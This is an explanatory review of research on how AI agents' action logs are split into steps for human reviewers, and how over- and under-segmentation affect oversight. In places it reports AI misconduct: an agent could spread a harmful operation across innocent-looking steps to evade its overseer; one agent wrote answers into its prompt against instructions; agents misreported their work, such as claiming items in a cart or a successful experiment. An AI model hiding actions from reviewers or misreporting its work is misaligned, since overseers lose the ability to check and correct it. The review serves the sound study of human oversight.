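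Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat user approval as a sign that a system is working well and train on it. Tired users approve things that are smooth and easy to skim, so training could produce more confident summaries and oversimplified plans. For step boundaries, this would mean that reviewers worn out by too many rows approve summaries that merge them, and training reinforces the merging until consequential actions no longer have their own rows. The paper presents the loop as a risk and gives no data showing that it has happened.

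It is a position paper, so it collects other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. Some of those findings come from settings far from agent review, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The paper considers the objection that these effects are temporary and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize, which requires keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. Anthropic's usage data give some support to this reply. The share of users with standing permission rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, so people were adapting, but by reducing the number of commands they were asked to approve.

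### Losing the thread

A label on a fragment describes what the agent did and usually leaves out why. In the 14-step version, the reviewer has to recognize that "Opened the export menu" was only a means to "Exported a PDF". Doing this for every operation means redoing the summarizer's work. Similar labels make it harder, and four of the fourteen begin with "Opened".

*Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* (Gold, Zacks and Flores, 2017) starts from a theory of memory that could explain why resemblance matters. In this theory, people form a separate mental model of each unit of activity they perceive, and similar models compete when people try to recall one of them. A boundary in the middle of a unit should therefore make recall harder, because the people, objects and purpose are much the same on both sides, whereas a boundary placed where a lot is changing separates unlike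 things.

They tested this with three films of about six minutes each, in which one person makes breakfast, decorates for a party or plants window boxes. In an earlier study, 208 viewers had marked where one large unit ended and the next began. The researchers added cues to the films. At each cue, the picture slowed and froze for a second, a bell rang, and a red arrow pointed at the object in use. One version of each film had cues at the boundaries, another had them halfway between boundaries, and a third had none. Each participant saw one film in each version. After a cued version, they also saw stills from the cued moments. They then wrote down as much of the activity as they could remember.

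The first experiment had 58 younger and 40 older adults, and the second had 40 of each. The second experiment dropped the arrows and gave the uncued films a recap too, a sped-up replay, so that neither the arrows nor the presence of a recap could explain the results.

| Share of actions recalled | Cues at boundaries | Cues mid-unit | No cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all actions | 29% | 27% | 26% |
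| First experiment, actions at boundaries | 37% | 31% | 27% |
| Second experiment, all actions | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| Second experiment, actions at boundaries | 36% | 30% | 28% |

Cues at the boundaries improved memory in both experiments, mostly for actions at those boundaries. Cues in the middle of a unit did no measurable harm and may have helped a little, although the researchers had expected them to damage memory for the boundaries. They suggest that even poorly placed structure may help people organize their memories. Another possibility is that any pause helps by giving people time to think. In a separate test of recognizing pictures from the films, both kinds of cue helped in the first experiment, but neither had a reliable effect in the second.

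This counts against the view that false boundaries do serious damage, but it doesn't settle the matter. Both cued versions of a film had about the same number of cues, so the experiment compared good placement with bad placement. The 14-step summary adds false boundaries to correct ones, a combination that no version of the films had. The participants also didn't have to judge whether any action was acceptable.

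Earlier studies found more harm. In an experiment by Boltz, described by Gold and colleagues, commercial breaks in a television detective programme improved memory of the programme when they fell between units and impaired it when they fell in the middle of units. The greater harm may be because a commercial is much longer than a one-second freeze and full of unrelated material. Extra rows about menus and scrolling fall somewhere between a freeze and a commercial. Zacks and Tversky had people learn assembly tasks, such as putting together a saxophone, from computer interfaces. Compared with plain video, interfaces that divided a task at sensible points improved learning, while those that divided it badly made learning worse. This experiment is closer to an agent summary than the film studies are, because the interface presented the steps and people had to use them.

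*Cueing natural event boundaries improves memory in people with post-traumatic stress disorder* cites a 2017 study by Flores and colleagues as evidence that people who are better at finding boundaries in activity for themselves also remember more, even after accounting for other cognitive abilities. According to *Effects of Language Proficiency on Selective Attention Patterns at Segmenting Boundaries*, the same study found that the benefit can last up to a month, which would be useful to someone investigating an agent's work weeks later. But people who find boundaries well may already understand the activity better, so giving reviewers good boundaries may not have the same effect.

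*From a Lived Event to Its Autobiographical Memory*, which used wearable cameras, bears more directly on how many steps to show. Among its healthy participants, those who divided their own experience into fewer, larger units were better at putting it in chronological order, though this too is only a correlation.

Extra boundaries can also help. *Walking through doorways helps remembering, but not for long* describes an experiment by Pettijohn and colleagues in which people learned 40 words in two sets of 20. They remembered more words overall if they walked through a doorway into another room between the sets than if they walked the same distance within one room. The finding supports dividing long, uniform material somewhere, but it is weak evidence about the effect of splitting a single operation, such as an export, because a list of words contains no operations to split.

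The effects in the film experiments are also small. Even the best-placed cues raised overall recall by only three or four percentage points, so one or two false boundaries in an agent's summary probably have little effect on a reviewer's memory of the run. A summary with mostly false boundaries could have a larger effect, but these experiments didn't test that case.

### Harm that no single row shows

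A reviewer can spot some harm only by considering several events together. If a summarizer gave every event in the Q3 report example its own row, correcting the figure would become "Scrolled to the revenue table", "Clicked a cell", "Cleared the cell", "Typed a number" and "Saved the report". Each is an ordinary spreadsheet action. The reviewer needs to ask whether the new revenue figure is right, and a row reading "Corrected a figure" is much more likely to prompt that question.

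Harm can also arise from a combination of operations. Suppose the earlier drafts were the only other files that contained the old revenue figure. Correcting a figure, emailing a report and deleting old drafts are each unremarkable, but together they leave the client with a number that nobody has checked and that the company can no longer compare with the original. No row in the reference segmentation describes this either, so it isn't purely a fault of over-segmentation. But the correction and the deletion are rows two and six in the reference, and rows five and fourteen in the 14-step version. A reviewer looking for suspicious combinations has 15 pairs of rows to consider in the six-row reference and 91 in the 14-step version.

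Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide its misbehaviour. For example, it could spread a harmful operation over many innocent-looking actions, and a summarizer that gave each action its own row would make the operation easier to miss.

One proposed remedy is batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the resulting changes at once, so the user can judge related actions together. The right batch for correcting the figure is a single operation. A batch that also showed the old figure being lost would have to run from the correction to the deletion, which spans 16 of the run's 20 events, and would be badly under-segmented as a single row.

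## What do too few steps cost the reviewer?

Under-segmentation can lead a reviewer to approve an operation they never considered. People accept or reject everything in a row together, largely because of its label, and experiments with incomplete lists suggest that they seldom notice what a list leaves out. In the closest test of merged against separated work, which comes from code review, merging did not measurably reduce the number of faults people found, but the reviewers could see all of the work they were judging. Most of the harm therefore probably comes from what a label omits rather than from the grouping itself.

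### One judgement for several operations

In the two-step version of the Q3 report example, the second row reads "Sent it to the client" and covers events 15 to 20. A reviewer will probably ask whether the client should have the report, remember requesting exactly that, and accept the row. But the row also covers the deletion of the earlier drafts, and the reviewer hasn't decided whether that was acceptable because the label doesn't mention it. The sharing change under "Prepared the report" goes unreviewed for the same reason.

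Short labels tend to leave out the operations that most need a reviewer's decision. A summarizer that has to describe six events in a few words will usually name the operation that best explains the group, which is likely to be the one the user asked for. An unrequested deletion doesn't help explain the other events in its row, so it is left out first. Rows that combine too many events may be common, since MAP merged neighbouring segments twice as often as it split them.

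When the row is a request for approval, even a user who notices the deletion might approve it, because refusing would also delay the email.

The approval can mislead other people later. If the company asks who agreed to let anyone with the link open the report, its records will show that the reviewer accepted the step containing that change.

### Unmentioned operations and shared labels

How much the reviewer misses depends on whether the label leaves an operation out or mentions it among others. If an agent emailed a client and deleted earlier drafts, the label "Sent it to the client" gives the reviewer no particular reason to look inside the row and find the deletion. With "Emailed the client and deleted earlier drafts", the reviewer can see the deletion in the label itself.

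A label that covers two operations is still a problem before the agent acts, because the reviewer has to approve or reject both together. It is less of a problem after the run, when the reviewer can easily object to just one of them. Reviewers may pay less attention to the second operation in a label than to the first, but that is much better than not noticing it at all.

Some labels fall between naming an action and omitting it. "Sent it to the client and tidied up" refers to the deletion, but in words that wouldn't worry anyone.

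### How people read an incomplete list

Reviewers could protect themselves by assuming that every summary leaves things out, but the experiments in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggest that people don't do this nearly enough. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, which engineers use to estimate how likely a system is to fail.

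*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone was warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would cause, with the estimates adding up to 100.

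Students who noticed the missing causes should have counted them under "all other problems". That category's share should then have equalled what the full-tree group gave to it and the three missing branches combined. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | If they had noticed everything | If they had noticed nothing |
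|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The last column, which is not in the original, shows what "other" would have received if people had ignored the missing branches and divided the 100 delays among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before. The first group of students came very close to that figure. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

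Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but the difference was larger than that suggests. With the same branches missing, the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment they should have made, while the students made less than a twentieth. The groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The mechanics still badly underestimated how much was missing from a diagram of something they repaired for a living.

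In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. By analogy, a summary that leaves out the sharing change and the deletion may make the whole run seem safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. Roughly, people may fail to think of causes they can't see (availability), may be unsure what each branch covers (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes (credibility). All three could affect someone reading an agent's summary. The reader may not think of the deletion, may not be able to tell what "Prepared the report" covers, and may trust a tidy list to include every important step.

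The percentages don't carry over to agents because the students were estimating how often cars break down, not checking a record of something that had happened. Reviewers probably err in the same direction, though, and they have two disadvantages the students didn't. The tree's branch for "all other problems" reminded the students that other problems existed, and a summary usually has no such row. The students also knew something about cars, whereas an agent with access to a shared drive could have done many things that a reviewer might not think of.

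The reviewer's one advantage is knowing what they asked for. A user who asked the agent to send something would question a summary with no row about sending. But they probably wouldn't notice a missing row about an operation they didn't expect, such as deleting drafts.

According to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), which summarizes the experiments, people also gave a branch more importance when they saw it as two separate branches. Adding detail within branches made little difference. If the same is true of summaries, giving the deletion its own row would draw more attention to it than adding three words to the label of the email row. But trivial operations would also seem more important when split into several rows. In the 14-step version, finding the report takes up three rows and deleting the drafts takes up one.

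### Code review with merged and separated changes

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Proposals often mix purposes, such as adding a feature and reorganizing old code. Researchers call these mixed changes tangled or composite. They resemble merged steps in a summary, and a reviewer can receive the same code all at once or in parts.

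di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, ran a controlled experiment on this with 28 developers, of whom 12 were professionals and 16 were graduate students. They worked with a small arcade game of about 3,000 lines. To get to know the program, each participant first added three features to it. They then reviewed two changes. One gave an enemy in the game new behaviour, and the other moved some code shared by all the enemies to a single place. Together the changes came to about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three defects in them.

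Half of the participants received both changes in a single proposal, and the other half received two proposals, one for each purpose. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, after balancing them for experience and knowledge of the game.

| Outcome (14 reviewers per group) | Merged | Split | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
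| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the work did not help people find defects. Each group could have found 42, and both missed more than half. Judging by a short questionnaire afterwards, the groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, although the group with two proposals rated the work as better organized.

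The split group did raise fewer false alarms. One reviewer in the merged group, for example, complained that a variable was never used, although the program needed it to count repetitions. The difference may be because the split group more often opened related files to see how the code fitted in before judging it, as screen recordings showed.

This result is weaker than it looks because it rests on seven false alarms in total and is the only one of the six main comparisons of defects, comments and timing that reached significance. A strict correction for six comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and the p-value of 0.03 is above that. The paper argues against such corrections. It also counts the extra suggestions among the benefits of splitting, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

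### What the equal defect counts mean

The merged group found slightly more defects, but it should have found fewer if merging hides problems. This is evidence against the claim, though weaker than it first appears.

The experiment was small, and the averages and standard deviations in the paper give a wide plausible range for the effect of splitting, from about 0.8 fewer defects found per reviewer to about 0.4 more. Reviewers in the merged group found 1.4 defects each, so splitting could still help people find a quarter more, but a much larger benefit is unlikely. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that a difference might appear with larger changes, or among people who review many changes a day, as someone supervising several agents does.

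A bigger problem for the comparison is that reviewers could see all the code even when the two changes were merged, whereas a merged step in a summary replaces its events with a label. The experiment is therefore closer to a merged step whose label mentions every operation, or one that the reviewer has already opened. It suggests that people can cope with two purposes at once when they can see both, but it does not show whether they would notice an operation that the label left out.

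The planted defects were also mistakes in requested work, so participants had to decide whether the code did its job. They didn't have to spot a change like the deletion in the Q3 report example, which worked perfectly but which nobody had asked for.

Finally, the reviewers could tell that the work was merged, and some in the merged group objected and asked for separate proposals. A person who reads "Sent it to the client" can't make that objection, because the row looks the same as a row for a single operation.

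So the equal counts are evidence against the strong claim that grouping operations makes people worse at judging them even when everything is visible. They give little reason to doubt the weaker claim that people can't judge what a label omits.

### Better answers from split changes

An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) first looked at how often programmers mix purposes in a single change. They judged 78 of 453 changes (17%) from four open-source Java projects to be composite. The share ranged from 8% to 29% across the projects.

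They then wrote software to separate the parts. It groups formatting-only changes together and links lines that depend on each other or were altered in the same way. For 54 of the 78 composite changes, its division exactly matched the one three human judges had agreed on.

Eighteen computer science students reviewed 12 of these successfully divided changes in two sessions. They saw the changes file by file, the usual way, in one session and divided by purpose in the other. They answered questions such as what a change did, whether it had any problems, and whether it also dealt with another issue. Their average score was 9.40 with divided changes and 7.94 with undivided ones (p = 0.01). They took about 41 minutes with divided changes and 36 with undivided ones, perhaps because the divided format was new to them.

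The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. Tao and Kim tested each student under both conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences in ability. Most of their questions were about what a change contained, while di Biase and colleagues mainly counted defects and measured understanding with four fairly easy statements. Separating changes may therefore help people work out what happened without making them much better at spotting mistakes. To discover that an agent deleted some files, a reviewer mostly needs to work out what happened.

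The students' scores overstate how well reviewers would do with agent summaries, for two reasons. The students were asked about further issues, so they knew there might be something else to find, and a summary gives no such prompt. They also saw only good divisions. Tao and Kim planned a further study of changes cut into too many pieces, which would have measured the effect of over-segmentation.

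Their collection of real changes includes some that closely resemble the merged step. Programmers attach a short message to each change they save, and it works much like a step's label. Two changes to JFreeChart, a program for drawing charts, had a message saying only that the code had been synchronized with another version. One switched a setting from false to true. The other added a pair of brackets whose absence had reversed the result of a test. Each was a single-line change that altered how the program behaved, and nobody could have learned of either from the message.

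The message for one change to Ant, a tool for building software, accurately described the main work, which dealt with read-only files, but didn't mention that the change also renamed a variable. The renaming introduced a bug. The programmer corrected it two versions later and remarked that no test seemed to catch the error.

Merged work is also harder to reverse. Tao and Kim point out that the usual tools let a programmer undo a whole saved change or a whole file, but not just the edits that serve one purpose. An "undo" button on each row of an agent's summary would have the same limitation. If one row covered both deleting drafts and sending an email, someone who pressed the button to recover the drafts would also be trying to unsend the email.

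### Patches written by coding agents

Coding agents have made tangled changes a more pressing problem. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that agents' patches, or sets of edits to a program, were twice as large as human-written ones on a standard benchmark. The paper's system, RucTangle, divides a finished patch into an ordered series of commits (saved changes with messages), each with one purpose.

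A language model groups the edits, puts the groups in order and writes a message for each. RucTangle then applies the commits one at a time and checks after each one that the program's tests can still load. If they can't, it tries a different order. If that fails, the model regroups the edits, up to twice. If the check still fails, RucTangle merges neighbouring commits until it passes.

The check prevents some harmful splits. Suppose one edit renames a storage option and another updates the default setting to the new name. The program can't start with only one of these edits, so they belong in the same commit. Agents' logs contain similar pairs, and a reviewer can't sensibly approve one half without the other.

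The researchers tested RucTangle on 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 100 Python projects. It divided them into a median of eight commits per patch, and every intermediate version passed the check. With four other methods, 21% to 37% of the divided patches had at least one version that failed. Dividing a patch into more commits did not remove the need to identify its purposes. A method that made every block of edits its own commit produced about 30 commits per patch, compared with RucTangle's average of nine, but it more often left most of a patch's newly working features in a single commit.

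A second system, TangleEval, measures whether the divided history is useful. It checks that the commits run and add up to the original patch, and it also tests the history on repair tasks. For these tasks, the researchers collected 453 patches that had broken something that previously worked. Other agents tried to fix the damage with or without the divided history. Agents given RucTangle's history also received the result of an automatic search for the commit where the tests began to fail.

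The share of successful repairs rose for both of the models tested most thoroughly, from 26.9% to 31.3% for one and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Of the other four models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. All six repaired the original damage more often, but five also broke other things more often.

The search result probably accounts for much of the gain. Two rival methods supplied divided histories without the search result, and they raised the success rates of the two main models by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. But the search works only if the history is divided, because it can't narrow down the cause of a fault within an undivided patch.

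A follow-up test comes closer to isolating the effect of merging. Jiang, Kim and colleagues took 150 of the divided histories and removed about half of the boundaries at random. They joined the messages of merged commits, so no label lost any information. One model's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. This drop reflects operations sharing a label rather than being omitted from it. It is small, about 14 repairs in 450 attempts, and could be chance. Part of it may also come from the automatic search, which could now point only to larger commits.

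Divided histories helped agents in these tests, but the paper leaves open whether they help people review code. The results are weak evidence about human reviewers, because an agent repairing a fault knows that something is wrong and can read every line of every commit, while a person may have to decide from a label whether anything needs attention.

The repair attempts also show that a misleading label can undo the benefit of a well-placed boundary. In one project, an agent had deleted the code that added line breaks to the end of a help text, which made eight tests fail. RucTangle isolated the commit responsible, but the commit message described the line breaks as "redundant", as if removing them had been an improvement. One repair agent found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but each time it went back to the message and considered whether the tests were wrong instead.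 It reached its limit of 80 actions without changing anything. In another attempt, the same model raised the same doubts but eventually restored the code.

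## Can expandable summaries remove the need to choose?

Expandable summaries only partly remove the need to choose. Their rows open to show what is inside, so a summary can include fine detail for people who want it and still give everyone else a short list. But a reviewer discovers an operation inside a merged step only by opening the right row, and usually has only the row labels to decide which one to open. In experiments so far, layered displays have made checking faster and more comfortable, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch an agent's mistakes.

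### A short list with the detail underneath

Putting the detail underneath a short list is attractive because people dislike both very fine and very coarse steps. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) had eight people try an agent that worked through a spreadsheet task one step at a time. Very fine steps felt verbose and interrupted their work, while steps that bundled many operations were hard to check.

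Several tools already offer both summaries and detail. Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that uses a web browser, lists the steps of its plan, and collapsing a step replaces its individual actions with a summary. *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugger for people who build software agents, combines summaries of the agent's messages with detailed inspection.

Anthropic made one such change to Claude Code, collapsing the names of the files it read into lines such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". According to *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, developers objected because they used the names for security checks and to stop the agent early when it was on the wrong track. The head of Claude Code defended the change as a way to help people focus on more important output. Users could still expand the line to see the names, but the developers' objection was valid.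 "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the files are all ordinary source code or include a file of passwords, so users have no reason to expand it.

What a row opens onto also matters. If the two rows in the under-segmented version of the Q3 report example opened directly onto raw events, a cautious reviewer who opened both would see 22 rows, counting the two labels and the 20 events, which is more than in the over-segmented version. If they opened onto the six operations, the reviewer would see eight rows. An expandable summary therefore needs a sensible level between the labels and the raw events, and a summarizer that missed the boundary between the email and the deletion may not be able to produce one.

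### Knowing which row to open

Merged labels usually name the operation the user asked for, so the rows that most need opening can look the most ordinary. Suppose a reviewer opens one row in ten at random and always notices any problem in the rows they open. They would find a deletion inside a row labeled "Sent it to the client" in one run out of ten. If the deletion had its own row, they could see it in every run without opening anything.

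Reviewers do choose what to look at. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers how they normally review AI agents' output. Thirteen said they skim and prioritize whatever seems important, and only two said they read the output from beginning to end. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper about agent-written summaries, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

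Labels influence these choices. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) quotes a participant who first read the titles of an agent's pages to decide which steps to check carefully. This strategy is sensible if the titles are good, but it leads the reviewer away from a merged step with a harmless-sounding title.

People may also leave detail closed even when they say they want it. Four of the eight people in the spreadsheet trial complained that they couldn't see how the agent had computed its results. Sabouri and colleagues added this information to their finished tool, PISTA, but only 6 of the 16 people in the next study used it. The second group was made up of different people and had limited time, so the low number doesn't prove that the feature was unwanted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of an interface that flags manipulative tactics in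 chatbot replies. Participants opened the details attached to a message when they wanted to know more, but engaged less with information that took more effort to reach. However, they were using a chatbot and weren't responsible for checking an agent's work.

Some errors are too small for any label to indicate. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed found by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. A row reading "Ran the experiment" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the error, even if its boundaries were perfect.

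### Three studies of Magentic-UI

The most direct evidence comes from the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each had 12 participants.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect tuna recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Most found the text and screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to relate to meaningful stages of the work. They also missed small errors that changed the result. In the completed attempts, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 savings calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

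Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely. One said they started with the high-level summary and clicked further only if they saw signs of inaccuracy. Someone reading this way would have no reason to check an estimated ticket price that looked plausible.

Opening a row also helps only if it contains good evidence. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and read in the log that all three items were in the cart, but the browser showed only two. The detailed entry was another of the agent's own descriptions, so the participant would have needed to check the browser to catch the error.

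For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of overview by hand and asked people whether the agent's answer to a question was right. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short explanation with underlined citations. The third listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had reported meeting, and any assumptions the agent had made. Clicking part of an overview opened screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted. The full trace, which listed the agent's actions and explanations, was always available alongside. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study.

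| Overview | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time | Times participants consulted the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.13% (9 of 23) | 91.67% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Citations | 52.17% (12 of 23) | 83.33% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds | 2 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65.22% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds | 8 |

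The flowchart is the closest of the three to a coarse list of steps, and people did worst with it when the answer was wrong. Across the three designs, six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Four participants, possibly including some of the same people, pointed to the evidence on display, so seeing supporting detail may reassure people who haven't examined it closely. Participants used the full trace only 14 times in 105 judgments, and half the participants never used it.

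The ranking of the three designs is much less certain. Each design had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. Only six judgments separate the best design from the worst. People also spent about a third longer with the list of requirements, and the extra time could account for some of their success. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size either, because a list of requirements doesn't divide the log into steps. It may work better because it shows people what to check, whereas a flowchart shows them what the agent did.

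The third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this linked display and four with the trace alone. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

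| Outcome | Trace alone | Linked display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

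The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small rise in accuracy came from the right answers. Participants rejected two of those when they had only the trace and none when they had the linked display.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether a verdict was correct. With the linked display, people's confidence averaged 4.82 when they missed an error and 4.23 when they caught one, so a reviewer who opens more rows only when unsure would often stop too early. The green ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick.

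Only the last interval in the table excludes zero, and only just. That interval compares 11 judgments with 11 others, some by the same people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The speed gain is plausible but unproven, and the equal number of errors caught doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

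Together the three studies had 28 different participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. In the second and third studies, participants knew that their job was to check whether an answer was right. None of the studies tested whether someone would open a harmless-looking row and find an operation that nobody had requested.

### When there is very little to open

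Choosing the right row is easy if there are only two or three. Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and shows them as working pages with the important parts highlighted. In 96 runs the researchers labelled by hand, only about a quarter of the agent's actions were useful for checking the answer. HANSEL reduced the average number of pages from 5.2 visited to 2.4 shown.

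Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary chat interface with source links for four others. In each task, they had to keep the agent's answer if it was correct and replace it if it was wrong. The complete log was available in both conditions. Everyone used the evidence pages in every HANSEL task, whereas half the participants in the second Magentic-UI study never used the full trace. Those who got the right answer averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the chat interface. When the agent was wrong, people corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the chat interface.

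HANSEL's list was short because it left things out, and it missed about 14% of the pages that the human annotators considered evidence. A user could discover these omissions from the log, but participants rarely started there. They went to the log first in about 4% of the HANSEL tasks they got right.

HANSEL also discards abandoned attempts and anything else that didn't contribute to the answer. This makes sense for checking an answer, but it would be a bad rule for reviewing actions. In the Q3 report example, deleting the drafts contributed nothing to the email, so a display that followed this rule would omit the deletion.

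### Measured accuracy and reported ease

The display in *Atlas*, designed for long research runs, draws each run as a branching tree with a node for each of the agent's turns. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did and why. The tree also shows directions the agent postponed or rejected. In the overview, neighbouring rejected directions share one tile, and zooming in separates them.

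Fourteen researchers each supplied two questions. An agent worked on each question for about 84 minutes on average and returned about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. The researchers then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in a standard workspace with a chat transcript and a file viewer. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. The transcript also recorded the rejected directions, but participants often struggled to find them there. Similarly, readers can miss an operation inside a merged row even though it is only a click away.

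Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and speed in *AgentGUI*. Their interface shows the same run in four views, including a feed of typed events, a timeline and a detailed debugging log. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using AgentGUI for one and the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's standard viewer, for the other. One run involved training an image classifier, and the other improving a prompt for medical questions. People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023).

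| Study | Participants | Measured accuracy, baseline → layered display | What participants reported, baseline → layered display |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, third study | 12 | 72.9% → 77.1% | Confidence 4.17 → 4.60 out of 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues (HANSEL) | 14 | 75.0% → 82.1% (p = 0.29) | Confidence 4.82 → 6.05 out of 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues (AgentGUI) | 8 | 80% → 93% (p = 0.031) | Less mental demand, effort and frustration |
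| Suh and colleagues (Atlas) | 14 | Not measured | Workload 12.0 → 8.8 out of 20 |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't show which display is best. Accuracy improved in every test, but only AgentGUI's gain is statistically significant, and it partly reflects one very low score of 50% with the dashboard. The reports of greater ease or confidence are more consistent, and they matter in their own right because people are more likely to keep using a display they find comfortable. But Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't establish better verification, and the Magentic-UI and HANSEL results show that confidence can rise without a clear improvement in accuracy.

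AgentGUI's gain also comes from a task that leaves out the hardest part of review, which is normally working out what to ask. The quiz asked for specific facts and told participants where in each interface to look. This was a fair way to compare two unfamiliar displays, but it limits what the results show about review. In one of the runs, the agent had written the answers to its practice questions into its final prompt, which its instructions forbade. The study can't show whether anyone would have noticed this without a question pointing them to it.

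A small trial of Atlas shows that what people learn about an agent's work depends on which view they open. Six participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. Most of them stayed in the chat and didn't discover the other views of the agent's output on their own. But one participant, who had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, opened the tree and saw that the agent had never obtained the intended data.

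### Which error becomes cheaper?

Layering reduces the harm from over-segmentation more reliably, provided the extra boundaries are below the top level. Suppose the six rows of the reference segmentation expanded to show the rows of the 14-step version. The eight false boundaries wouldn't affect a reviewer until they opened a row, and they would then see only the fragments of that one operation. This works even if the reviewer doesn't suspect a problem, but the summarizer has to group the fragments correctly. If it splits one operation across two top-level rows, each row will show only part of that operation when expanded.

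Expandable summaries make under-segmentation less of a problem mainly for people who already have a reason to look. Someone who finds a week later that the drafts are missing knows to search for a deletion, and can open rows until they find it. AgentGUI's results suggest that a layered display would help them, since its users also knew what they were looking for. A reviewer checking an apparently successful run has no such lead. They could open every row, which is practical for one run with two or three rows, but over a hundred runs they would have to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

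Even if a reviewer expands the row "Sent it to the client" before the agent acts and sees that it includes a deletion, they can't reject the deletion alone unless the interface lets them approve or reject each operation in it separately.

Designers could give reviewers a reason to open a closed row by adding a note to its label, such as "Sent it to the client (includes 1 deletion)". But to add that note, the summarizer has to identify the deletion as needing more attention than the other events in the row, and a summarizer that can do this could give the deletion its own row instead.

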